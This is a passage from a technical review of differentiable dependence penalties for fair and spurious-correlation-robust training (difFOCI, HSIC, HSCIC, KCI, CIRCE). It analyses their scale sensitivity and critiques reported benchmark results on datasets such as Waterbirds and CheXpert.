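- At β = 100,000, the rate is zero to any precision a computer can hold. The staircase is back.

Training still worked at β = 100, presumably because real batches contain enough nearly tied neighbours to leave some gradient.

The paper concludes that tuning β brings only minor gains, but one set of its results suggests that the choice of β may matter more. When the penalty was combined with group DRO, a training method that puts more weight on the groups with the highest loss, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 90.0% at β = 1 and 87.2% at β = 5, with reported spreads of 0.4 and 0.6 points. The same row lists 97.2% at β = 0.001, which is probably a misprint for 77.2%, since it would be the best result in the sweep and contradicts the statement that very small values have no effect.

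The batches were also very small, with eight images per step in the chosen Waterbirds setting for ordinary training. By the paper's counts, 3,554 of the 4,795 training images share one background, so about 9% of randomly drawn batches contain only that background. In those batches the surrogate is zero divided by zero, so an implementation has to skip the penalty or replace its value.

### Shrinking the features lowers the surrogate

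β and the distances enter the softmax only as the product βd_ij. Dividing every feature by ten therefore has exactly the same effect on the surrogate as lowering β from 5 to 0.5. Shrinking all the features together leaves T unchanged, and the unsmoothed estimate too, because everyone keeps the same nearest neighbour. The surrogate does change, and the following derivation from the formula shows how far.

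Suppose six people have a single feature Z. The three with A = 0 all have Z = 0, and the three with A = 1 all have Z = d. Each person with A = 1 is at distance 0 from the two others in the same group and at distance d from the three in the other group. The weight on the same group is w̄ = 2/(2 + 3exp(−βd)), and the surrogate is 2w̄ − 1.

| Gap d between the groups | Surrogate at β = 5 |
|---|---|
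| 2 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | −0.18 |
| Approaching 0 | −0.20 |

In every row the unsmoothed T_n is 1, and anyone who sees Z can sort the six people into their groups without error. When all distances are practically equal, the smoothing spreads the weight for each person with A = 1 evenly over the five others, two of whom are in the same group, so the limit is 2 × 2/5 − 1 = −0.2.

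As the features shrink toward zero, the surrogate approaches −1/(n − 1) for two equal groups in a batch of n, or about −0.016 for 64 people. The unsmoothed estimate averages exactly this value when the features carry no information about the group. A surrogate at this value could therefore mean either that the features carry no information about the attribute or that they are tiny.

The task loss does little to prevent this shrinkage, because the final layer can undo it with larger weights. Weight decay, which difFOCI's training includes, penalises those larger weights but also favours smaller weights in the layers that produce the features. The pseudocode standardises the input X but not Z. The conditional penalty has the same weakness. As Z shrinks, the distances in Y and Z together approach the distances in Y alone, the two softmax averages become equal, and T_{n,β}(A, Z | Y) goes to zero.

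No published experiment appears to report whether training takes this route. It cannot be all that happens on Waterbirds, because a network that only shrank its features and enlarged its final layer would make the same predictions as before, and its worst-group accuracy would have stayed near 60% instead of rising to 85.7%. But a network could reduce its reliance on the background and also shrink whatever background signal remains. Comparing the typical distance between features with and without the penalty, or computing the unsmoothed T_n on a large held-out sample, would help distinguish the two effects.

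### Keeping scale out of the penalty

One remedy is to standardise each feature across the mini-batch just before computing the distances, so that its standard deviation is always 1 and shrinking the features has no effect on the penalty. The standardisation has to come after any layer with a learnable scale, since otherwise the network can shrink the features again. With eight images per batch, the standard deviations will be noisy.

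Even with standardised features, the network can lower the estimate by adding noise. Suppose one standardised feature reveals the group, with values of −1 and +1, and the network adds 100 features of pure noise. Distances between people are then around 14 and vary by about 1 from pair to pair, while belonging to different groups adds only about 0.14, so the group has little influence on who is near whom. The same happens to the unsmoothed estimate, so the problem comes from using distances in many dimensions, not from the softmax.

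Another remedy adapts the temperature to the data, for instance by setting β to 5 divided by the median distance in the mini-batch. Kernel methods often choose their widths this way. In the six-person example, nine of the fifteen pairs are at distance d, so the median is d, βd is always 5, and the surrogate stays at 0.98 however small the gap becomes. If backpropagation treats the median as a constant, each gradient step still favours shrinking the features, even though recomputing the median at the next step removes the gain. If the gradient also passes through the median, the terms that favour smaller features cancel exactly. A single temperature computed from the whole data set before training would give β a sensible scale at the start but would not stop the features from shrinking afterwards.

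Kernel penalties have a related problem, because their values depend on the kernel's settings. *Kernel Dependence Regularizers and Gaussian Processes with Applications to Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) introduces a normalised penalty to reduce this sensitivity.

Ranking each feature would remove its units, and Dette and Han note that suitable rank transformations make the unsmoothed coefficients unaffected by any strictly increasing change of scale. During training, though, the ranks of Z would need a smooth substitute. Kim (2025) proves in *Structural Incompatibility of Differentiable Sorting and Within-Vector Rank Normalization* that a common family of these substitutes also depends on scale. In Kim's example, doubling two numbers leaves their order unchanged but lowers the smooth output from 0.27 to 0.02.

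### Other smooth versions of ξ

Gimó, Vladimirova and colleagues, in *Independence-based Fairness via CvM Regularization*, penalise the predictions instead of the features. Their loss is L + λξ(S, Ŷ), where S is the protected attribute, A in the notation used here. They call ξ the Cramér–von Mises coefficient, after a classical way of comparing distributions through squared differences. *Fairness seen as Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) gives the formula for the index, which treats the prediction as the variable to be explained:

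ξ(Ŷ, A) = ∫ E[(F(t) − F(t | A))²] dF(t) / ∫ F(t)(1 − F(t)) dF(t)

F(t) is the share of all predictions at or below t, and F(t | A) is the same share within one group. The numerator is the variance of F(t | A) across groups, averaged over thresholds, so this is Chatterjee's coefficient again. If Gimó and colleagues write ξ as Chatterjee does, their penalty also takes the variables in this order, which is the reverse of difFOCI's.

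With the order reversed, two groups of equal size and no tied scores, the coefficient is 1.5 times the squared gap between the groups' acceptance rates, averaged over all the score cut-offs the lender might use. An average squared gap of 0.01, which corresponds to a gap of about 10 percentage points, gives a coefficient of 0.015. If the two groups' scores do not overlap, the coefficient is 0.5. Because the coefficient averages over cut-offs, it can stay low despite a large gap at the one cut-off in use. A gap of 20 percentage points confined to 5% of the cut-offs contributes only 0.003.

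Gimó and colleagues tested the penalty on small and large tabular datasets and found that it lowered demographic-parity scores. They also proposed a procedure for choosing λ and the other training settings. Because a prediction is usually a single number, their method avoids computing distances between long vectors. The method does not directly limit what can be inferred from the features.

Outside fairness, *XicorAttention* (Kimura, Izumitani and Kashima, 2025) uses a differentiable ξ in transformers that forecast time series. Transformers normally determine which parts of their input to combine by taking dot products between pairs of learned vectors, called queries and keys. XicorAttention replaces the dot product with ξ, computed between the entries of the two vectors. Both vectors change during training, so the method has to smooth the sorting of one and the ranking of the other.

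Kimura and colleagues sort with SoftSort, which replaces the exact reordering with softmax weights much like difFOCI's. They add a straight-through step, so the forward computation uses the exact order and only the gradient comes from the smooth version. They rank with the method of Blondel and colleagues, which treats every possible ranking as a corner of a geometric solid and projects the values onto that solid. This takes only n log n time, but the result again depends on how large the values are relative to a smoothing setting.

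With a straight-through step, difFOCI would report the unsmoothed T_n as its penalty, so shrinking the features could no longer make the penalty look small. But the gradient would still come from the softmax and would still push towards shrinking.

In forecasting tests, replacing the usual attention in the PatchTST model with XicorAttention cut the squared error by 9.1% on exchange-rate data, but the same replacement in iTransformer raised it by 35% on road-traffic data. Kimura and colleagues suspect that the traffic variables have mostly linear relationships, which ξ detects poorly. Accuracy also dropped noticeably when ξ was computed from only 32 pairs of entries, and they recommend at least 128. By comparison, difFOCI estimated dependence from 8 images at each Waterbirds step.

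## What did training with the rank-based penalty achieve?

Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues used difFOCI against unwanted attributes in two ways. First, they added a penalty on T(A, Z) to the task loss on seven image and text benchmarks and measured accuracy. Second, they trained features on tabular data to maximise T(Y, Z | A), then checked how well another network could predict A.

### Waterbirds

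Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Its training set has 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, but only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A network that classified these images by background alone would be right on 95% of them but wrong on every image in the two small groups. The failure would be easy to miss in average accuracy but clear in worst-group accuracy, which would be zero.

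The same paper studies group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), which uses the attribute labels in a different way from a dependence penalty. It puts no constraint on the features. It minimises the loss of the worst-off group:

min over networks of max over groups g of (average loss in group g)

During training, the method keeps a weight for each group and shifts weight towards the groups with high loss. On Waterbirds, it would raise the weight for the group of 56 waterbirds on land as long as the network kept misclassifying them.

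| Training method | Average accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3 | 60.0 |
| Ordinary, with penalty | 93.7 | 85.7 |
| Group DRO | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Group DRO, strong weight decay | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| Group DRO, early stopping | 93.2 | 86.0 |
| Group DRO, with penalty | 93.5 | 87.2 |

Adding the penalty to ordinary training raised worst-group accuracy by 25.7 points and lowered average accuracy by 3.6 points. On 10,000 new images with the same group proportions as the training data, the lower average accuracy would mean about 360 more mistakes, while the smallest group would contain only about 117 images. The trade-off makes sense for someone who expects the group proportions to change, or who cares about every group equally.

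The penalty gained 10.3 points over plain group DRO, but most of that gain was available without the penalty. A large network can fit every training image, which brings all the group losses close to zero and leaves group DRO nothing to reweight. Sagawa and colleagues prevented this by stopping early or by using much stronger weight decay. Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues merge these two methods into one row of their table, which pairs the worst-group accuracy from early stopping (86.0%) with the average accuracy from stronger weight decay (96.6%). Compared with the results Sagawa and colleagues reported for early stopping, the penalty adds 1.2 points to worst-group accuracy and 0.3 to average accuracy.

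The table also gives group DRO with the penalty an average training accuracy of 80.1%, which can't be right because its worst-group training accuracy is listed as 99.2%. Sagawa and colleagues report 80.1% for their early-stopped model, so this looks like a copying error.

A bigger doubt concerns the baseline of 60.0%, which exactly matches the 2019 figure. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tried 50 random combinations of learning rate, weight decay and batch size for each method, and chose the best model by its worst-group accuracy on validation data. Ordinary training then reached 85.5% on Waterbirds, with no penalty and no attribute labels outside the validation set. Group DRO reached 87.1%, and discarding images until all four groups were the same size did best, at 89.1%. Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues (David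 Lopez-Paz is an author of both papers) also tuned their penalised models and selected them by worst-group accuracy, so 85.5% is the fairer baseline. The penalty improves on it by 0.2 points.

The penalty seems to have affected training. When the researchers set β to extreme values that disable it, worst-group accuracy fell back to about 61%. If they kept the other settings fixed, the penalty explains the difference at those settings, although good tuning can reach the same accuracy without it.

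The penalty's effect is surprising, given how small the penalty was. The chosen λ was 0.001 for ordinary training and 0.1 for group DRO. The surrogate for a two-valued attribute cannot exceed 1, so the penalty added at most 0.001 to the loss in ordinary training, about the same as the loss on one image that the network classifies correctly with 99.9% confidence. The penalty probably mattered mostly late in training, when the network already fitted most images that well.

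The batches were also small, with 8 images for ordinary training and 32 for group DRO. Only about a third of random batches of 8 contain an image whose background conflicts with its bird, compared with about four fifths of batches of 32. In a batch with no such image, the background always matches the bird, so the penalty penalises features that identify the bird as much as features that identify the background.

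### Six more benchmarks

The researchers ran the same comparison on six other datasets. The figures are worst-group accuracies in per cent.

| Dataset | Task | Attribute | Ordinary | Ordinary, with penalty | Group DRO | Group DRO, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? | Negation words | 66.9 | 77.6 | 77.0 | 77.5 |
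| CivilComments | Is an online comment toxic? | Mention of a demographic group | 64.1 | 66.3 | 70.2 | 70.3 |
| CelebA | Is a celebrity's hair blond? | Gender | 65.0 | 89.3 | 88.8 | 89.8 |
| NICO++ | Which of 60 kinds of object is shown? | Context, such as grass or water | 39.3 | 47.1 | 38.3 | 46.3 |
| MetaShift | Cat or dog? | Background | 80.9 | 83.1 | 86.2 | 91.7 |
| CheXpert | Is a chest X-ray free of findings? | Race and gender combined | 50.1 | 54.4 | 73.9 | 75.3 |

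The penalty gained between 2 and 24 points over ordinary training, with a median of 6. The median gain over group DRO was about 1 point, and the gain exceeded 1.5 points only on NICO++ and MetaShift. The second comparison is fairer because the penalty and group DRO both require the attribute of every training example, while ordinary training does not. The penalty alone scored higher than group DRO alone on MultiNLI, CelebA and NICO++, but lower on the other three datasets, by almost 20 points on CheXpert.

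*Change is Hard* (2023), the benchmark study whose set-up the researchers followed for most of these datasets, suggests why the penalty did so little on CheXpert. In that study, resampling the X-rays so that both labels appeared equally often raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 74.3% without using race or gender. The main difficulty on CheXpert seems to be that one label is rare, which a dependence penalty does not correct.

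On CelebA, the apparent gain depends heavily on the baseline. Ordinary training scored 41.1% for Sagawa and colleagues, 57.6% in *Change is Hard*, 65.0% for Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues and 79.7% for Idrissi and colleagues. The penalised model scored 89.3%, which is an improvement of between 10 and 48 points. Results for regularised or tuned group DRO vary much less, with Sagawa, Idrissi, Lehman Pavasovic and their colleagues reporting between 86.7% and 88.8%.

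The NICO++ result is the most interesting because some combinations of object and context are missing from the training set. Group DRO cannot give more weight to a group with no examples, and *Change is Hard* found that rebalancing the data did not help with missing groups either. A penalty that discourages features from encoding the context could help with unseen combinations, and here it added about 8 points to both methods. But each group has only 50 test images, so 8 points corresponds to four images in the worst group. With up to 360 groups, the lowest score is also partly due to chance.

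In ordinary training, the penalty changed average accuracy by between −0.5 and +1.0 points on these six datasets, compared with −3.6 on Waterbirds. The larger drop may be because attribute and label are much more closely tied on Waterbirds. If the features were simply the correct label, T(A, Z) would be 0.75 on the Waterbirds training set. The same calculation, using the group counts that Idrissi and colleagues list, gives 0.09 for CelebA, 0.06 for MultiNLI and 0.02 for CivilComments, where average accuracy changed by −0.5, +0.5 and +0.6 points. This order is consistent with the idea that a marginal penalty reduces accuracy more where a correct prediction itself reveals the attribute, but four datasets are too few to establish this, and the smaller changes could be noise.

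The code is public, but no independent replication of these results appears to have been published, nor any later comparison that includes difFOCI.

### What the accuracies reveal about the features

None of the benchmark experiments trained a probe, a separate model that tries to predict the attribute from the finished features. On Waterbirds, however, the accuracies are enough to show that the background is still recoverable. The network trained with the penalty classified 99.9% of its training images correctly, and the background matches the bird in 95.0% of all the training images. Guessing "land" whenever the network predicts a landbird, and "water" otherwise, must therefore be right on at least 94.9% of those images, compared with 74% for always guessing "land".

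Any accurate bird classifier will have this leak on data with these proportions. For identifying a shortcut, it matters more whether the features reveal anything about the background beyond what the bird already reveals, that is, whether Z ⊥ A | Y fails. High worst-group accuracy cannot show whether it fails, because the final layer may not use background features that are still present in Z.

*Change is Hard* gives good evidence that networks can work this way. The study rebalanced the training data either for the layers that produce the features or for the final classifier. On datasets with spurious correlations, rebalancing for the classifier alone raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points on average, while rebalancing for the features alone lowered it by 0.3. On Waterbirds, a method that trains a network in the ordinary way and then refits only its last layer reached 89.0%, higher than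 either of the penalised models in the Waterbirds table. That method does nothing to remove the background from the features. A model could therefore reach a worst-group accuracy of 85.7% even if its features describe the background in detail.

Models in *Change is Hard* with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, meaning that when such a model makes a particular prediction, that prediction is more often wrong. For a chest X-ray classifier, this could matter as much as worst-group accuracy.

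Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues also present saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence a prediction. For each map, they computed the gradient of the predicted class's score with respect to every pixel, kept the largest value across the colour channels and rescaled the results to run from 0 to 1. In ten randomly chosen photographs, the penalty often moved the bright areas from the background to the bird. The effect was clear for ordinary training but slight for group DRO.

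These maps are evidence that the penalised network relies less on the background for its predictions. They reveal little about what Z contains, because the gradient passes through the final layer. If that layer gives a background feature no weight, the feature contributes nothing to the map, however precisely it encodes the background. Rescaling each map separately also removes any information about the strength of the background's remaining influence, so the brightness of a bird in one map cannot be compared with that of a pond in another.

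### Maximising what the features add to the attribute

The second use of difFOCI trains features to maximise T(Y, Z | A), without a penalty. This objective measures how much the features improve prediction of the label Y over using the attribute A alone. Here the researchers did test whether A was recoverable. They trained one network to predict Y from the original inputs without A, and another to predict Y from the difFOCI features. They then trained a three-layer network to predict A from the last layer of each. The table gives test accuracies in per cent.

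| Dataset | Attribute | Label, original inputs | Label, difFOCI features | Attribute, original inputs | Attribute, difFOCI features | Share of largest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | Marital status | 90.1 | 89.4 | 70.9 | 63.8 | 60 |
| Student Performance | Sex | 75.7 | 72.7 | 71.2 | 48.9 | 50 |
| ACS Income | Sex or race | 81.3 | 83.0 | 66.0 | 52.7 | 50 for sex, 62 for race |

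The last column gives the accuracy of always guessing the largest group, which is the baseline for judging leakage. On the bank data, accuracy of 63.8% is only 3.8 points above this baseline, down from 10.9. On the student data, the margin falls from about 21 points to nothing. The paper does not specify whether the ACS Income figures refer to sex or race. Sex is more likely, because 52.7% would be nine points below the baseline for race, which would be odd for a trained network. If they do refer to sex, the margin falls from 16 points to 2.7.

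The student result is based on very few people. The paper lists 395 records for this dataset. If one tenth were used for testing, as in the paper's other experiments, the test set would contain about 40 students, and an accuracy near 50% would have a standard error of about 8 points. That is much larger than the reported spread of 1.1, which describes variation between training runs.

The probing network took its input from the last layer of a model trained to predict Y, which comes after the difFOCI features. Further computation can lose information about A but cannot add any, so the difFOCI features themselves may contain more of it than the table suggests. The researchers also did not report the same test for features trained to maximise T(Y, Z) without conditioning, so it is unclear how much of the reduction comes from conditioning on A and how much from compressing the inputs into features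 useful for predicting Y.

The objective itself does not reward the network for removing A from its features, because adding a copy of A to them leaves the score unchanged. The features Z enter the formula for T(Y, Z | A) only through P(Y ≥ t | Z, A), which already conditions on A, so a copy of A in Z does not change that probability.

A real network does not receive A as an input, so it can copy A only through proxies, and keeping them sometimes raises the objective. In the earlier example, the lender's postcode feature identifies an applicant's group 80% of the time. If 60% of northern applicants and 40% of southern ones repay, whichever group they belong to, then within each group the postcode explains 0.2² × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.0064 of the 0.2464 variance in repayment, so T(Y, Z | A) is 0.026 for the postcode alone. If the lender has no better predictor of repayment, the network must keep the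 postcode to maximise the objective, and the group remains recoverable with 80% accuracy.

The objective can even favour features that are useless without A. Suppose I is +1 for applicants with high incomes and −1 for the rest, A is +1 for one of two equal groups and −1 for the other, and half of each group has a high income. The features Z = I and Z = I × A get the same score, because each can be calculated from the other and A. But I × A on its own carries no information about income, so a final layer that receives only I × A could not use it to predict repayment.

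Lehman Pavasovic and colleagues write that the optimisation "heuristically seems to favor solutions less predictive of" the attribute, but they do not claim that it must. A plausible reason is that a network that has to choose which inputs to keep would gain little from keeping a pure proxy. If repayment depended only on group membership, for example, the postcode would add nothing once A was known, and its score would be zero.

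A simpler version of the method, which learns one weight per input column and drops columns whose weights fall below a cutoff, fits this explanation. On the student data, it dropped 11 of the 30 columns when conditioned on sex, seven more than without conditioning. But on ACS Income, conditioning on race and sex also led it to drop years of schooling, which should predict income within almost any group. The choice of columns therefore probably depends on the cutoff and the course of training as well as on what each column adds to A.

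## How do kernel penalties enforce independence, outright or given the label?

difFOCI needs smoothing because the unsmoothed estimate changes only when somebody's nearest neighbour changes. Kernel penalties do without this step. They compare every pair of people through a similarity that already varies smoothly with the features, so the estimate has a usable gradient as it stands. The standard measure of this kind is the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which Gretton and colleagues introduced in 2005.

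### HSIC as a covariance between similarities

A kernel takes two objects and returns a number that expresses how similar they are. For feature vectors the usual choice is the Gaussian kernel:

k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / (2σ²))

Identical vectors have similarity 1, and the similarity falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The width σ sets how quickly it falls. For a group attribute, a simple kernel l(a, a′) is 1 if two people belong to the same group and 0 otherwise.

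If the features reveal the group, people with similar features will more often belong to the same group. HSIC measures this tendency as a covariance between the two similarities. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (2014) gives its population value:

HSIC(Z, A) = E[k(Z, Z′) l(A, A′)] + E[k(Z, Z′)] E[l(A, A′)] − 2 E[k̄(Z) l̄(A)]

Z′ and A′ belong to a second person, drawn independently. k̄(Z) is the average similarity between one person's features and everybody else's, and l̄(A) is the same average for the attribute. An ordinary covariance between the two similarities would be E[kl] − E[k]E[l], but HSIC first subtracts each person's averages, so someone who resembles everyone does not count as evidence of dependence.

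To estimate HSIC from n people, one puts the pairwise similarities into two n × n tables, K for the features and L for the attribute. The matrix H = I − 11ᵀ/n subtracts row and column averages, and the estimate is

HSIC_n = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

The trace multiplies K by the centred L entry by entry and adds up the products.

In the account-number code from the lender's network, southern applicants have Z = 0 and northern ones have +1 or −1. If a sample contains two southerners from one group and two northerners, one with each sign, from the other, then with σ = 1 the similarity is 0.61 between a southerner and a northerner and 0.14 between the two northerners. Centring turns the entries of L into +0.5 for the same group and −0.5 for different groups. Over the whole table, the same-group similarities add up to 6.27 and the different-group ones to 4.85, so the estimate is 0.5 × (6.27 − 4.85)/9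 = 0.079.

Four people are too few for this value to mean much, because shuffling their groups at random gives 0.090 on average. In a mini-batch of 64 with the same proportions, the estimate is 0.046, while shuffling gives 0.0025 on average. Unlike T_n, the estimate is never negative, so random variation keeps its average above zero even when there is no dependence.

### What a Gaussian kernel adds

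With the linear kernel k(z, z′) = zz′, the same code gives an HSIC of exactly zero. HSIC is zero when Cov[f(Z), g(A)] = 0 for every pair of functions f and g that the two kernels can represent. A linear kernel can represent only linear functions of Z, so the penalty compares only the groups' average features.

Comparing groups with a Gaussian kernel is like placing a Gaussian bump at each person's features, averaging the bumps within each group, and comparing the resulting blurred distributions. Gaussian blurring weakens fine detail but never removes it entirely, so the blurred distributions match only if the original distributions do. Kernels with this property are called characteristic, and with them HSIC is zero exactly when Z ⊥ A.

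*Kernel Dependence Regularizers and Gaussian Processes with Applications to Algorithmic Fairness* nevertheless uses a linear kernel on the predictions, because this makes it easy to connect the penalty with Gaussian processes, a family of probabilistic models for unknown functions. The paper acknowledges that, with this kernel, average predicted income would be the same for men and women, but the variance could still be larger for one of them, and the top 10% of predicted earners could all have the same gender.

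With a Gaussian kernel, HSIC is exactly zero only when the variables are independent, but it can be tiny when they are dependent. If two groups alternate in stripes and the pattern repeats once per σ, the kernel reduces the pattern's contribution to HSIC by a factor of nearly 400 million. Shrinking the features also lowers HSIC. Dividing the lender's code by ten, with σ still at 1, lowers the estimate for the batch of 64 from 0.046 to about 0.00001, although the absolute value of Z still reveals the group. HSIC with a fixed width is therefore sensitive to scale, as difFOCI is.

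### Why a continuous label is a problem

HSIC enforces marginal independence, but whether that is the right target can depend on how the data arose. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues show in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) that a predictor unaffected by changes to A satisfies different conditions under different causal structures. If the label causes the input, as when a bird's species determines the photograph, they recommend penalising dependence given the label.

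If the label Y takes only a few values, one can compute HSIC separately for each value, but a continuous label such as income or camera angle has no such subgroups. Splitting its range into 50 bins would leave about five examples per bin in a batch of 256, and Y would still vary within each bin.

*A Measure-Theoretic Approach to Kernel Conditional Mean Embeddings* (Park and Muandet, 2020) defines a conditional version of HSIC called HSCIC. It is a function of y, and its value at each y can be thought of as the HSIC between Z and A among people with Y = y. With characteristic kernels, it is zero for almost every y exactly when Z ⊥ A | Y. *On Distance and Kernel Measures of Conditional Independence* (Sheng and Sriperumbudur, 2019) independently proposes a similar criterion and connects it to distance-based measures. Because the data contain no repeated samples at a given y, Park and Muandet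 estimate HSCIC by regression, which also uses data from people with nearby labels.

Like binning, regression on a mini-batch is unreliable because the batch contains few examples with nearby labels. CIRCE (Conditional Independence Regression Covariance), by Pogodin and colleagues, does the regression outside the mini-batch.

### Daudin's characterisation

CIRCE relies on a theorem that Daudin published in 1980. Z ⊥ A | Y holds exactly when

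E[g(Z) · (h(A, Y) − E[h(A, Y) | Y])] = 0

for all functions g and h with finite variance. The bracket is a residual, the part of h(A, Y) that the label does not predict. Conditional independence means that no function of the features correlates with any such residual.

Subtracting E[g(Z) | Y] from g(Z) as well would change nothing, because E[g(Z) | Y] depends only on Y and the residual averages zero at every value of Y, so their product averages zero too. Skipping this step saves compute. The features change at every training step, but A and Y are data, so a regression of A on Y done before training stays valid throughout.

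The function h must depend on Y as well as A. Suppose a network codes the two groups as +1 and −1 among applicants who repaid and as −1 and +1 among those who defaulted. If the groups and the repayment outcomes are equally common and unrelated, the covariance between Z and the residual of A cancels across the two outcomes. Setting h = A × Y, with both coded as ±1, makes the covariance between Z and the residual of h nonzero.

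Jiang and Veitch use a simpler condition in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts* (2022), which requires only that one variable itself be uncorrelated with the residual of the other. They note that this is necessary but not sufficient for conditional independence. Xu and colleagues had already built a fairness penalty on Daudin's theorem, but with the roles reversed. They subtract the conditional mean from functions of the features, which change during training, and train an adversary to enforce the condition.

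### CIRCE step by step

Checking every g and h is impossible, so Pogodin and colleagues use kernels to supply the functions. Any kernel is a dot product between longer vectors, l(a, a′) = ⟨ψ(a), ψ(a′)⟩, and for a Gaussian kernel these vectors have infinitely many entries. One never has to write them out, because the calculations use only the dot products.

1. Before training, set aside M examples for which A and Y are known. Fit a kernel ridge regression that predicts ψ(A) from Y. Its prediction μ̂(y) is a weighted sum of the vectors ψ(a) of the held-out examples, with weights (K_Y + λ_r I)⁻¹ k_Y(y). K_Y holds the label similarities among the held-out examples, and k_Y(y) holds their similarities to y. Leave-one-out cross-validation, which has a closed formula here, selects the ridge parameter λ_r and the width of the label kernel.
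2. For each person i in a mini-batch of size B, form the residual r_i = ψ(a_i) − μ̂(y_i).
3. Add up, over all pairs, the product of feature similarity, label similarity and agreement between residuals:

CIRCE_B = Σ_ij k(z_i, z_j) · k(y_i, y_j) · ⟨r_i, r_j⟩ / (B(B − 1))

4. Multiply the result by λ and add it to the task loss.

With a yes-or-no attribute, ψ(A) can be A itself. In the lender's data with repayment rates of 60% and 40%, a repayer belongs to the northern-majority group with probability 0.6. If that group is coded as 1, repayers in it have residual 0.4 and other repayers have residual −0.6. Each pair of repayers contributes its feature similarity times the product of its residuals, which is 0.16 for two from the northern-majority group, 0.36 for two from the other group and −0.24 for a mixed pair. If feature similarity does not depend on group, these contributions average to zero.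 The perfect predictor Z = Y therefore has a population CIRCE of zero, but its HSIC is positive.

For Gaussian kernels, Pogodin and colleagues prove that the penalty's population value is zero exactly when Z ⊥ A | Y. The terms that pair a person with themselves bias the estimate by order 1/B, but they don't change the gradient, because a person's similarity to themselves is 1 whatever Z is. Shrinking the features can still lower the penalty, because it makes all pairs equally similar and the residuals then average out.

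### The slow part of the error

The estimate differs from the true value by an amount of order

1/√B + 1/M^((β − 1)/(2(β + p)))

Here β, between 1 and 2, describes how smooth the relationship between label and attribute is, and p describes how quickly the eigenvalues of the label kernel decay. In the favourable case, where β = 2 and a Gaussian kernel makes p close to 0, the held-out regression adds an error of order 1/M^(1/4), the best rate any regression method can guarantee under these conditions. Halving this error takes sixteen times as many held-out examples, whereas halving the mini-batch error takes four times as many examples per batch. If β is close to 1, more held-out examples barely reduce the regression error.

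Mini-batch noise changes from step to step and partly averages out, but the regression stays fixed during training, so its errors recur at every step. If it misses part of the relationship between Y and A, the residuals still depend on Y, and the penalty can discourage features merely because they predict Y.

### What HSCIC and KCI require instead

The Kernel Conditional Independence test (KCI) also compares residuals. Zhang, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *Kernel-based Conditional Independence Test and Application in Causal Discovery*, compute

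KCI = tr(K̃_ZY · K̃_A) / n

K̃_ZY is the table of similarities for Z and Y together after a kernel ridge regression on Y removes what the label predicts, and K̃_A is the same for A. The test that uses these tables was designed to run once on a fixed dataset. As a penalty, it would need a new regression for the features in every mini-batch. HSCIC needs three regressions, one for ψ(A), one for the features' kernel vectors and one for the two jointly, and the last two involve Z.

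The survey *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) puts KCI's computing time on the order of n³, which is manageable for 256 people. The bigger problem is that each regression involving Z can be fitted only to the mini-batch, while CIRCE's regression can use thousands of examples. Zhang and colleagues report that underfitted regressions produce false alarms and overfitted ones hide real dependence, and they advise choosing the settings carefully when Y has many dimensions. Repeating that choice at every training step would be impractical.

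### CIRCE's experiments

Pogodin and colleagues compare CIRCE with HSCIC and with the Generalised Covariance Measure (GCM), which takes the covariance between the residuals of A and of Z without first passing them through kernels.

The first tests use 10,000 simulated examples each, with 8,000 for training. The network's inputs include the attribute itself and a variable W, which replaces Y in the penalty. The attribute is W² plus noise, and it strongly affects the quantity that the network predicts. The researchers measured how much the prediction varied when they set the attribute to other values. Without a penalty, this variance was 0.18 in one simulation and 0.26 in another. Each of the three penalties reduced it to below 0.000003.

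The prediction error rose from 0.0002 to about 0.20 in one simulation and from 0.03 to 1.17 in the other, with almost no difference between the three penalties. Some increase is unavoidable when the attribute matters for the target. But the data had been scaled to unit variance, so an error of 1.17 is no better than always predicting the mean. The networks in that simulation may have become invariant by predicting nearly a constant.

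The methods' results diverged as the number of dimensions increased from 2 to 20. With a many-dimensional attribute, CIRCE and HSCIC had similar trade-offs between accuracy and invariance, while GCM lost more accuracy for the same invariance. With a many-dimensional W, HSCIC deteriorated steadily and failed completely at 20 dimensions, while CIRCE still worked and lost less accuracy than GCM. Regressions on a mini-batch should perform worst in this setting.

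The image experiments use shortcuts that disappear at test time:

- **dSprites** contains simple drawn shapes. The network predicts a shape's vertical position, and its horizontal position is a less noisy clue to the label during training. There are 589,824 training images, 5,898 held-out examples and 1,024 images per batch.
- **Extended Yale-B** contains photographs of 28 people's faces. The network predicts the camera's angle, and the attribute is the direction of the light. There are 11,405 training images, 1,267 held-out examples and 256 images per batch.

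In one version of dSprites, the attribute is the label plus noise. GCM did well, CIRCE matched it when the penalty was strong, and HSCIC did worse. In another, the attribute A is symmetric noise unrelated to the label, and the horizontal position is Y + αA². The residual of A is A itself because A is unrelated to the label, and its covariance with A² is zero because A is symmetric, as in the earlier example of a rescaled age. CIRCE had the lowest error on test images without the shortcut, followed by HSCIC, with GCM well behind.

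On the face images, CIRCE had only a small advantage over HSCIC at the best penalty weight, and GCM was numerically unstable. Pogodin and colleagues present the image results as curves over ten training runs, without a table of errors. They also find that leaving the held-out examples in the training set makes little difference on dSprites, so using CIRCE need not shrink the training set.

These experiments are better evidence for CIRCE as a penalty on predictions than as a penalty on features. In the image tests, the penalised Z is the network's output, a single number, instead of a layer with hundreds of features. The researchers judged success by accuracy after the shortcut disappeared, but did not train a probe to recover A.

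### FairSplit's two-part embedding

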